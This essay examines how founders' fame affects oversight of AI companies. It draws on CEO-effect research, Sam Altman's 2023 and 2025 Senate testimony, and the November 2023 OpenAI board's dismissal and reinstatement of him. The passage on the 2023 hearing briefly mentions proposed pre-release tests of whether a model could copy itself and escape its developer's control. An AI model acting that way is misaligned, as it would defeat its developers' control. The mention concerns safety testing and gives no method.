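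Malmendier and Tate divided the companies by how well their rules protected managers from being removed in a takeover. Share performance fell and pay jumped after an award only where managers had the most protection. Where shareholders had strong rights, winners did about as well as the non-winners they were paired with, or slightly better. Malmendier and Tate conclude that companies should monitor chief executives more closely after they win awards.

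If the same pattern holds in AI, fame would do the most harm at companies whose founders nobody can remove. Musk's and Zuckerberg's voting control protects them better than any takeover defence, whereas OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust at least have the formal power to act. But Malmendier and Tate measured shareholder returns, so their data cannot show whether an admired founder becomes more willing to release a risky model or ignore his safety staff.

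### How much one leader matters

None of this settles how much credit a leader deserves. Management researchers have tried to measure it since 1972 by calculating the "CEO effect", the share of the differences in firms' performance that goes with differences between their chief executives:

CEO effect = variance in performance between chief executives ÷ total variance in performance

Suppose a company earns 4%, 5% and 6% on its assets in three years under one chief executive, and then 8%, 9% and 10% under the next. The average over the six years is 7%. The squared distances of the yearly figures from 7 are 9, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 28. Replacing each year's figure with the average for that year's chief executive gives three fives and three nines. Each of these is 2 away from 7, so the squared distances add up to 24. The CEO effect is 24 ÷ 28, or about 86%.

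Real studies use thousands of firms and first remove the variation in results explained by the year, the industry and the firm. If every company in the sample had gained four points in the fourth year, the researchers would attribute the whole rise to that year, and the CEO effect would be zero.

A CEO effect of 20% means that differences between chief executives account for a fifth of the variation in companies' profits, not that a chief executive produced a fifth of the profits. If all chief executives were equally good, the effect would be zero, even if no company could survive without one. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that most estimates are close to 15%.

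Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, defends his 2014 argument that most of the measured CEO effect is chance. If you draw six numbers at random and give three to each of two chief executives, their averages will almost never be equal. The formula counts that difference as an effect of leadership, and over many such draws it would produce an average CEO effect of 20%.

Fitza tried this on a large scale, using data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). He calculated the CEO effect from the firms' real results, then replaced those results with random numbers and calculated it again. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise and then changed the method.

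| Calculation | CEO effect, real results | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, standard method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, standard method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of chief executives and other categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza subtracted the effect that random numbers produce, using the top of its likely range, and concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance could clearly be attributed to chief executives. Quigley and Graffin replied that the random effect is a known by-product of the method. Their sample had 20,348 yearly results and 2,228 more chief executives than firms, and 2,228 is 11% of 20,348, the same effect they got from random numbers. The usual statistical correction for having many categories removes this effect. So does a multilevel model, which accounts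 for the grouping of yearly results by chief executive, chief executives by firm, and firms by industry.

Quigley and Graffin have the stronger argument about luck that changes from year to year, but luck that lasts is harder to remove. They concede that a chief executive may inherit a product developed under a predecessor, or a lawsuit, as Mary Barra did at General Motors with the recall of faulty ignition switches. They expect such luck to cancel out over many executives, because it makes some look better than they are and others worse.

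That works for averages but not for variances. Suppose skill alone would give chief executives' results a variance of 3, and lasting luck, unrelated to skill, adds a variance of 2. The method attributes the full variance of 5 to the chief executives. Fitza answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. How far he is right depends on how much of a company's luck lasts for its chief executive's whole tenure, which is very hard to observe.

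Even if Quigley and Graffin's 21.8% is right, nearly four-fifths of the variance has some other source, and their model leaves half of it unexplained. Other managers account for some of the rest. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers' effects were important, though smaller than the chief executives'. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), however, refined the standard method in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* and found a much larger CEO effect.

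The press may also have had good reason to pay chief executives more attention over time. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) examined 1,015 American firms and found that the share of variation in profit margins attributed to the chief executive rose from 4.1% in 1950–1969 to 16.2% in 1990–2009. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that Americans came to see chief executives as more important partly because chief executives had more influence on results. This explanation fits AI rather well, since earlier research had found larger CEO effects in fast-growing industries than in slow ones. But the unexplained share of the variation also rose, from 12.3% to 44.7%, so luck may have come to matter more too.

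Nobody can calculate the chief executive's effect on results for most of the AI companies, because the method compares successive chief executives of the same firm. Quigley and Graffin had to drop every firm that had only one, and Anthropic, xAI and Meta have each had only one. A reporter who credits Meta's results to Zuckerberg may be right, but no statistical method can yet separate his influence from everything else specific to Meta.

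### Stories about a single case

Blame matters at least as much as credit, because it affects whom the public wants to punish and what it wants to change. In experiments described in his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar tested how the form of a news story affects blame. He distinguished episodic stories, which show a particular person or event, from thematic stories, which deal with trends, policies and general conditions. An episodic story about poverty might follow one family that cannot pay its heating bill, while a thematic one might report that the number of poor Americans has risen since the government cut welfare.

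Iyengar had adults watch a tape of several television news reports. The tapes differed in only one report, which he randomly assigned to be episodic or thematic. He then asked viewers to say in their own words what caused the problem and what would solve it. Those who saw the episodic version, which covered a particular case, were more likely to hold poor people responsible for poverty and less likely to mention the government or society. Stories about crime and terrorism had broadly similar effects, but viewers blamed unemployment on the economy and the government whichever version they saw.

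American television news consisted mostly of episodic stories, and he concluded that this made viewers less likely to hold elected officials responsible for problems that officials could do something about.

A founder-centred story resembles Iyengar's episodic stories because it explains a general problem through one person. If the resemblance is close enough, readers of a story about Altman's recklessness would blame Altman more and ask less of the legislators who set the rules for testing models. However, the people in Iyengar's stories were often poor or out of work and had little control over what had happened to them. Altman has a great deal of control over OpenAI, so he deserves some of the blame. A story about rules and committees could lead readers to blame him too little.

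Researchers could test this cheaply by writing two accounts of one safety failure at an imaginary company, one about the founder and one about the committee and the regulator, and randomly assigning readers to them. They would then ask readers who was to blame and whether the remedy was a new chief executive or a new law. Researchers do not seem to have done this for AI companies. Failed replications of Meindl and Ehrlich's experiment suggest the effect would be small, though a real founder's reputation might make it larger. Even a clear result would apply only to people who had read one article a few minutes earlier, while a senator may have been reading about Altman and Musk for years.

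## Founders as witnesses before legislators

Besides reading about founders, members of Congress can question them in person and under oath, usually in front of cameras. Altman testified to Senate committees in May 2023 and May 2025, and gave opposite answers when asked, in effect, whether AI companies should need the government's permission to release their most powerful models.

### How a hearing works

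Outside witnesses speak to committees, the smaller groups of members who do most of the detailed work on bills, and never to the full House or Senate. As Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, committees hold hearings to collect views on legislation, oversee government agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees. Members and their staff suggest witnesses, but the chair, who comes from the majority party, makes the final choice. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Most people who are invited are eager to accept, and a committee can subpoena those who aren't.

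Witnesses submit a written statement, give a shorter version aloud and then take questions from each member. Members can send more questions later, as four senators did after Altman's 2023 hearing. The official record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains about 56 pages of speech and more than 1,400 pages of statements, written answers, letters and reports. Staff who draft a bill can use all of it, but a reporter on deadline will probably use only the speech.

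Testimony can give members of Congress an idea, or the details they need to turn an idea into a bill. It also puts a witness's position on record, so members can quote it to the witness later. A witness who knowingly lies commits a crime. But testimony has no legal force of its own. An idea normally becomes law only after both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it, and a witness who tells a committee what his company intends to do doesn't oblige the company to do it.

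Ban and colleagues collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations supplied 8.9%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, and trade associations 6.5%. A celebrated founder counts the same as a plant manager from the same company, so the data cannot be used to test whether fame leads to invitations.

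House committees invited more witnesses from corporations, universities and federal agencies when a hearing was not about a particular bill, and more from unions, trade associations and membership groups when it was. Ban and colleagues think members first want to learn about a subject and then, once there is a bill, want to know who will support or oppose it. Neither of Altman's hearings was about a particular bill. If the same pattern holds in the Senate, he spoke when senators were most open to persuasion but still a long way from passing anything.

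Congress has fewer experts of its own to check such witnesses than it once had. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on technology since the 1970s. In the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% relative to the trend in other committees. This evidence comes from only two committees, and something else may have changed for them in those years. Senators have also acknowledged the lack of expertise. In 2023 John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Altman and his fellow witnesses to assume that "Many Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence".

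### 2023: Altman asks for a licence

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first in a series of hearings on AI on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a software-generated copy of his voice. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of the AI industry.

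Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman recommended a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests a model would have to pass before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit whether companies complied.

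Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, pressed Altman on which models would need a licence. Altman thought a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easiest to set, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as helping someone create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

The senators were mostly warm toward Altman. Cory Booker called him "Sam" and "a bit of a unicorn", and invited him to explain why OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked about his pay and, on hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, told him he needed "a lawyer or an agent". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate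 to "plead with us to regulate them", and Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for also meeting senators privately.

These exchanges encouraged senators to judge a proposal by the man who made it. Someone who asks for rules and owns no shares seems disinterested, but OpenAI's investors and employees had a great deal to gain or lose from a licensing system, whatever their chief executive earned.

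Some senators were less receptive to Altman. Marsha Blackburn repeatedly interrupted him about paying musicians whose songs had trained AI models. Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Lindsey Graham asked, "why are you so willing to have an agency?" Altman replied that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's downsides, and Graham, who already favoured an agency, did not ask whether licensing might also disadvantage OpenAI's competitors. He was much harsher with Montgomery, who doubted that a new agency was necessary, and the difference seems to have had more to do with the witnesses' views on the agency than with Altman's fame.

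Much of the press coverage focused on Altman. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) led with his call for an agency, and GeekWire (2023) found him in "marked contrast" to earlier technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, a frequent target of senators' anger. Marcus had also asked for an agency, with the power to recall products, and for a safety review before wide release like the one for new medicines. But a call for regulation is more surprising from a chief executive than from a professor. Such a call is not a reliable sign of good faith, since Sam Bankman-Fried had asked Congress for rules on cryptocurrency in the year before his exchange, FTX, collapsed. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Altman and other technology leaders had warned against rules they considered too heavy-handed.

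### What happened to the proposals

The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, and observed that their positions echoed Altman's testimony. That does not mean he persuaded them. Michael Bennet had introduced a bill for a federal commission on digital platforms in 2022, and Booker said at the hearing that Bennet and Welch were working on one together. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which has a licensing commission, before asking Altman whether AI tools needed licences too. Altman probably made an existing idea more respectable by showing that the best-known company in the field would accept it.

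In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a law requiring developers of advanced models such as GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing such a law.

In October 2023, President Biden acted without Congress and issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and to share the results of safety tests. The computing threshold resembled the one Altman had described to Ossoff, but researchers had been discussing such thresholds before he testified. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

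### 2025: Altman asks for speed

By the second hearing, on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), Cruz said he hoped the hearing would find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". He called the hearing "Winning the AI Race", which framed AI as a contest. All four witnesses were company executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The panel had no critic like Marcus.

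Altman now called it "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier testimony, because an agency that withholds a licence until a model passes its tests is requiring approval before release. He also preferred one light set of federal rules to 50 sets of state rules.

On one small matter, Altman wanted less government involvement than his fellow witnesses. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop standards. In the committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Su, Intrator and Smith all answered yes, while Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

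Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described Altman's audience as "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". Lawmakers from both parties were friendly. "Let's allow these people to do what they do best," Cantwell urged, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported "a notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders.

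At least one senator, the Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester, asked Altman about OpenAI's organisational changes and whether it would honour its charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). Three days before the hearing, the company had dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business.

The industry did not get the law it wanted, despite a friendly hearing. Later that month the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have brought the country much closer to the single set of rules Altman wanted, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Hawley and Blumenthal did not change their minds when Altman did. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would stop companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which suggests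 that they had not wanted such rules only because Altman recommended them.

### Why his answer changed

One explanation is that Altman followed the politics of the day. Axios (2025) reported that the tone in Congress had "shifted dramatically in favor of scant, if any, regulation". A request for a licensing agency would not have persuaded Cruz and might have lost OpenAI goodwill. The other executives were also in line with the committee, and PBS reported that all four urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects. Smith had changed his emphasis too. In September 2023 he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he supported licensing for some high-risk uses of AI. Since executives at different companies moved in the same direction at the same time, Altman's character is probably not the cause.

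The other explanation is that OpenAI's interests had changed. In 2023 it led the field and its products were new. By May 2025 it had announced plans with its partners to spend as much as $500 billion on American data centres, for which it needed permits and electricity. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a model almost as good as OpenAI's best. Any delay in releasing a model would have hurt OpenAI more than in 2023.

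The transcript doesn't fit very well with the cynical version of this explanation, that Altman wanted licences in 2023 to keep small rivals out. He asked senators to spare small companies and open-source projects, and according to GeekWire he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. A licensing requirement could still have slowed a challenger about to cross the threshold.

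In 2025, the political mood in Washington favored what OpenAI wanted, so either the mood or the company's interests could explain Altman's testimony that year. Cases where politicians wanted regulation that would have cost OpenAI money are more useful for telling the two apart. In May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, a threat he withdrew within two days. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed an AI safety bill that California's legislature was about to pass, arguing that such rules should be federal. These cases suggest that the company's interests mattered more than the political mood, though the mood probably explains why Altman was so blunt in 2025.

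He may also have sincerely changed his mind, perhaps because he had come to worry more about China. But his argument from 2023 makes this harder to believe. He told Hirono then that licences were meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, and not for the models of the day. Two years of rapid progress should have made that case stronger.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

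Legislators can reject a founder's proposal and still accept his view of the technology. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such agreement in six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with Altman's. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages of testimony by theme, and noted what the speakers seemed to assume about AI.

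Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators shared. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman testified that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. The second assumption is that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development, although some experts had called for one. The third is that the success of American AI companies serves American values, especially against China. Leach argues that together these assumptions make strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic.

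Her claim that the speakers "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong. Her findings count ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them simply as industry and five more as having partial or former ties to it. Some of those five were critics, such as Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Only two of the 21, Altman and Dario Amodei, ran companies that develop the most capable models. Even so, the eight industry witnesses make up 38% of the list, a much larger share than corporations had among the witnesses that Ban and colleagues counted, though six hearings on one subject are a small sample.

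It is also unclear who influenced whom. Leach describes senators as taking up ideas from industry, but sometimes the senators spoke first. At Altman's hearing, Blumenthal and Durbin both praised AI's potential before any witness testified. Leach quotes both Booker and an Nvidia executive using the image of a genie in a bottle, but Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" in May 2023, four months before the executive used the image. The senators may have picked up these ideas from the press or in private meetings with companies, but hearing transcripts cannot show that.

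Leach looked for assumptions that favour the industry and illustrates them with examples, but she does not count how often witnesses or senators challenged them. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would limit AI companies' power, but at the hearing she quotes, Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

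Her examples suggest that these ideas don't depend on a famous speaker. They came from Altman, IBM's Montgomery, Nvidia's chief scientist and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and critic of the industry, who valued the technology at $14 quadrillion or more. If the industry persuades legislators mainly through beliefs like these, a little-known vice president could do it nearly as well as Altman, with less press coverage.

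### Experiments on whether a chief executive's word counts

Hearings cannot show how much the speaker matters, because nobody can hold the same hearing twice with a different witness. Two teams have tried to measure this in experiments on "CEO activism", in which chief executives speak out on social or political questions that have little to do with their business.

In *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, Toffel and Chatterji (2019) tested whether chief executives' statements changed public opinion on two issues. One was Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015, which critics feared would let businesses discriminate against same-sex couples. Some participants read a question about the law that mentioned opponents' worries about discrimination without naming a speaker, while others read a version with a similar warning from Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, or from another business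 or political leader. Cook's opposition lowered support for the law. In the other experiment, chief executives' statements in favour of acting on climate change made no difference.

Chatterji told strategy+business's *The CEO as Activist* (2017) that chief executives might be able to influence opinion as much as prominent politicians, and that Cook's stand had made consumers more inclined to buy Apple products. This influence doesn't prove that chief executives have special authority, because many people may have been hearing about the risk of discrimination for the first time and might have reacted the same way whoever mentioned it.

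In the same interview, Chatterji noted that many commentators credited pressure from Cook and other executives with getting Indiana's governor and legislators to revise the law. This is closer to the influence that matters for AI governance, but Indiana's politicians had to consider jobs as well as speeches, because Bill Oesterle, the chief executive of Angie's List, had halted the company's expansion in Indianapolis over the law.

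*Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) reports two experiments on 514 elected officials from American counties, townships and towns. In the first, all the officials read that police killings of Black men had increased debate about reform. A randomly chosen group also read that Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted a national register of police misconduct and stricter rules for no-knock raids. The statement named companies such as Walmart and Delta Air Lines, but no individual executive.

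The two groups supported these reforms equally. The estimated effect of the statement was zero on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.18 points either way, so a large average effect is very unlikely. Democrats who read the statement moved slightly towards the reforms and Republicans slightly away, but these shifts could be due to chance.

The second experiment tested how officials respond when a chief executive speaks out. Officials imagined that a large company wanted to open a site in their region. Half also read that its chief executive had taken positions on social issues that most people in their community found objectionable. These officials were less willing to meet him in private, by 1.1 points on a five-point scale, and less willing to campaign publicly for the site, by about the same amount. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, as did officials who considered attracting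 business especially important and those who did not. Among officials who liked big business, willingness to meet the chief executive fell from 4.3 to 3.0.

Poliquin and Hou tested only unpopular opinions, because splitting the sample further would have made the results less precise. Their findings therefore do not mean that officials avoid outspoken executives in general. Senators were happy to meet an outspoken Altman in 2023 and 2025, and both times he told most of them something they already believed.

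Neither study settles the question for AI. Most people have had opinions about policing and discrimination for years, whereas many senators in 2023 were still learning what a language model was and might have been easier to persuade. A paragraph in a survey is also a weak substitute for a three-hour hearing that follows private meetings. And the officials in Poliquin and Hou's sample run towns and counties and, unlike senators, have no specialist staff to tell them what a Business Roundtable statement leaves out.

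The biggest difference is that Altman knows more about OpenAI's models than any senator does, whereas Cook has no special knowledge of religious freedom law and Walmart's chief executive has none of policing. OpenAI would also bear the cost of any rules for its models. A legislator who ignored Walmart on police raids could reasonably want Altman's advice on how to test a model, and could just as reasonably distrust it. An experiment that gave legislators the same licensing proposal under Altman's name, Marcus's name or no name would show which reaction is stronger.

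## The OpenAI board and the removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Altman was already the public face of AI, so the episode is a test of whether fame protects a founder from the people who oversee him. Several participants have since described the events under oath, mostly in the lawsuit Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI.

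### What the board had the power to do

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money but kept its nonprofit in charge. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the nonprofit owned a small company that managed both the partnership in which employees and investors held stakes and the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit's directors could therefore decide almost anything for the whole group, and investors had accepted this in writing. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

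In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three, whom OpenAI called independent, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* noted that investors had no seat on the board, unlike at most start-ups. Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* reported that investors could not vote directors out either, because the bylaws allowed only directors to elect or remove directors.

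Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, lets a board appoint and remove a company's officers unless the company's own rules say otherwise. DarrowEverett's *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman's Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* explains that many companies limit this power by requiring shareholders' consent for certain decisions. OpenAI's investors had no such veto, so the votes of four of the six directors were enough to remove Altman.

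Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. After three directors left in 2023, Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo, made up largely of screenshots he had received from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He used a disappearing email, and he didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

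### Five days in November

On Friday Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula One race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells the scene from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, in which Altman asks how he can help. OpenAI (2023) then published the board's statement, which attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process" that had found Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example. It made Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition".

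Brockman, who had lost his position as chairman but was supposed to keep his job, resigned within hours. Three senior researchers followed.

On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. Some of OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly, and said he disagreed. He also testified that Anthropic proposed a merger that weekend in which its leaders would run both companies. The other directors were more open to this than he was, but the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

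On Sunday evening the talks about Altman's return broke down. Murati had been trying to rehire him, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit.

Later on Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the text while signatures were still coming in. By Tuesday at least 725 of roughly 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever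 also signed, writing publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. The new board promised an independent review, and OpenAI announced on 29 November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

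### Who had the right to remove whom

*AI coup* (2023), published by the technology site SiliconANGLE on the day of the dismissal, had a headline that began "AI coup: Sam Altman fired from OpenAI". The article also quoted the board's reason for firing him. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, described "a surprise coup by the company's board". It also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who called the affair a "half-baked coup by three people", although four board members had removed Altman.

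A coup is usually a seizure of power by people who have no right to it. Taken literally, the word implied that Altman was the rightful ruler of OpenAI, when he was legally an employee whom the directors could dismiss. However, business journalists often use "coup" for any sudden, secretive change at the top, and the directors had kept their plans from the board's chairman. Altman had reportedly tried to get Toner off the board after she published a paper that he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and CJR called this an "attempted coup" too. Removing her would also have been lawful, because the bylaws allowed directors to remove each other.

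TheWrap, an entertainment news site, used more neutral words. It headlined its first-day story "OpenAI Leadership Shakeup" and cited the board's reason in the rest of the headline (TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*).

Reporters also credited Altman personally with the company's success, which made the board's decision look stranger. In an Associated Press story the next morning, O'Brien (2023) wrote that Altman had "catapulted ChatGPT to global fame". Altman decided to release ChatGPT and promoted it heavily, but hundreds of people built it, and its popularity surprised the company.

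By Monday several outlets were explaining OpenAI's governance as well as covering Altman. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors were independent of Microsoft. But these articles tended to treat that independence as a design fault. The Economist's headline called the structure "weird", and Fortune (2023) wrote that it had "backfired". Reuters pointed out that boards that choose their own members are very common among nonprofits, though it was unusual for such a board to control a company worth more than $80 billion.

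A few people defended the directors, or at least their right to act. Ezra Klein, a columnist at The New York Times, wrote that week that he did not know whether they had been right to fire Altman, but that the board existed to be able to shut the company down and had turned out to be unable to. Aprill and her co-writers argued some weeks later that reporters had focused on "the wrong actor" and should have focused on the nonprofit. If the directors could no longer supervise Altman, they wrote, then dismissing him was responsible. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's Attorney General that the directors seemed to have lost their seats for doing their job, which suggested that the nonprofit was not really in control.

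### What the board did not say

The directors never published the evidence behind their statement that Altman was "not consistently candid", so reporters offered theories. Reuters suggested that a research breakthrough called Q* had played a part, which several sources then disputed. Others wrote about a quarrel between Toner and Altman, or about her ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is influential among people who worry about AI. CJR misquoted the board's phrase as "less than candid", which sounds like a single lapse rather than a habit.

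Toner testified at the 2026 trial that "a phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior'", referring to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also testified that the board had learnt about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. A former director who had voted for the dismissal described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

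If the directors had said even part of this in November 2023, staff and reporters would have had something specific to discuss. But Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and biographer of Altman, reported in 2025 that they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they had just put in charge. The evidence also had weaknesses. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's word for several of the accusations in his memo, had not spoken to most of the people it named, and had not thought to check. Some witnesses at the trial blamed the board's lawyers for bad advice, but *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that governance experts thought the directors' own handling was more likely the problem.

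Altman and Brockman were free to talk. Brockman posted an account of the dismissal on X, and on Sunday Altman posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge at OpenAI's office, which the board offered nothing to counter.

One effect of this silence appears in the staff's letter, which complained that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly asked for specific facts and that the board had never provided written evidence. The directors had 52 pages of evidence from Sutskever and Murati, who both signed the letter. Staff might have signed even after reading those pages, but the directors did not share them.

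### Why the directors gave way

Nobody could legally force the directors to reinstate Altman, but they gave way because they came to believe OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Sutskever testified that he had signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction. Common explanations for why a new chief executive could not have kept the company together are Altman's public standing, the money employees stood to make, Microsoft's offer and the board's poor preparation.

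Microsoft's offer did the most to make the staff's threat to leave believable. Fortune (2024) put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion. The company had no vote, but it could hire everyone who left. When he returned, Altman thanked Nadella and his colleagues, who "were ready to welcome all of us". Without the offer, several hundred people would have had to look for jobs one by one, and the directors could have hoped that most would change their minds. The offer owed something to Altman's standing in the industry. Microsoft would have wanted to protect its investment whoever ran OpenAI, but Nadella hired Altman and Brockman before the staff letter appeared, presumably because he expected others to follow them.

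Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of $80 billion or more. Aprill and her co-writers thought the letter would have meant more if its signatories had had no interest in that valuation. Toner said much the same on a podcast in May 2024, but added that other employees cared about their colleagues or their work, and that some were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people. Sutskever testified under oath that he had not been worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

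About 94% of the staff signed the letter, so there are too few refusals to show whether employees with large holdings were more likely to sign than those with none. The signatories probably also included many recent recruits with little to sell. The share sale gave people a reason to want the crisis over quickly, but it doesn't explain why they thought only Altman could end it.

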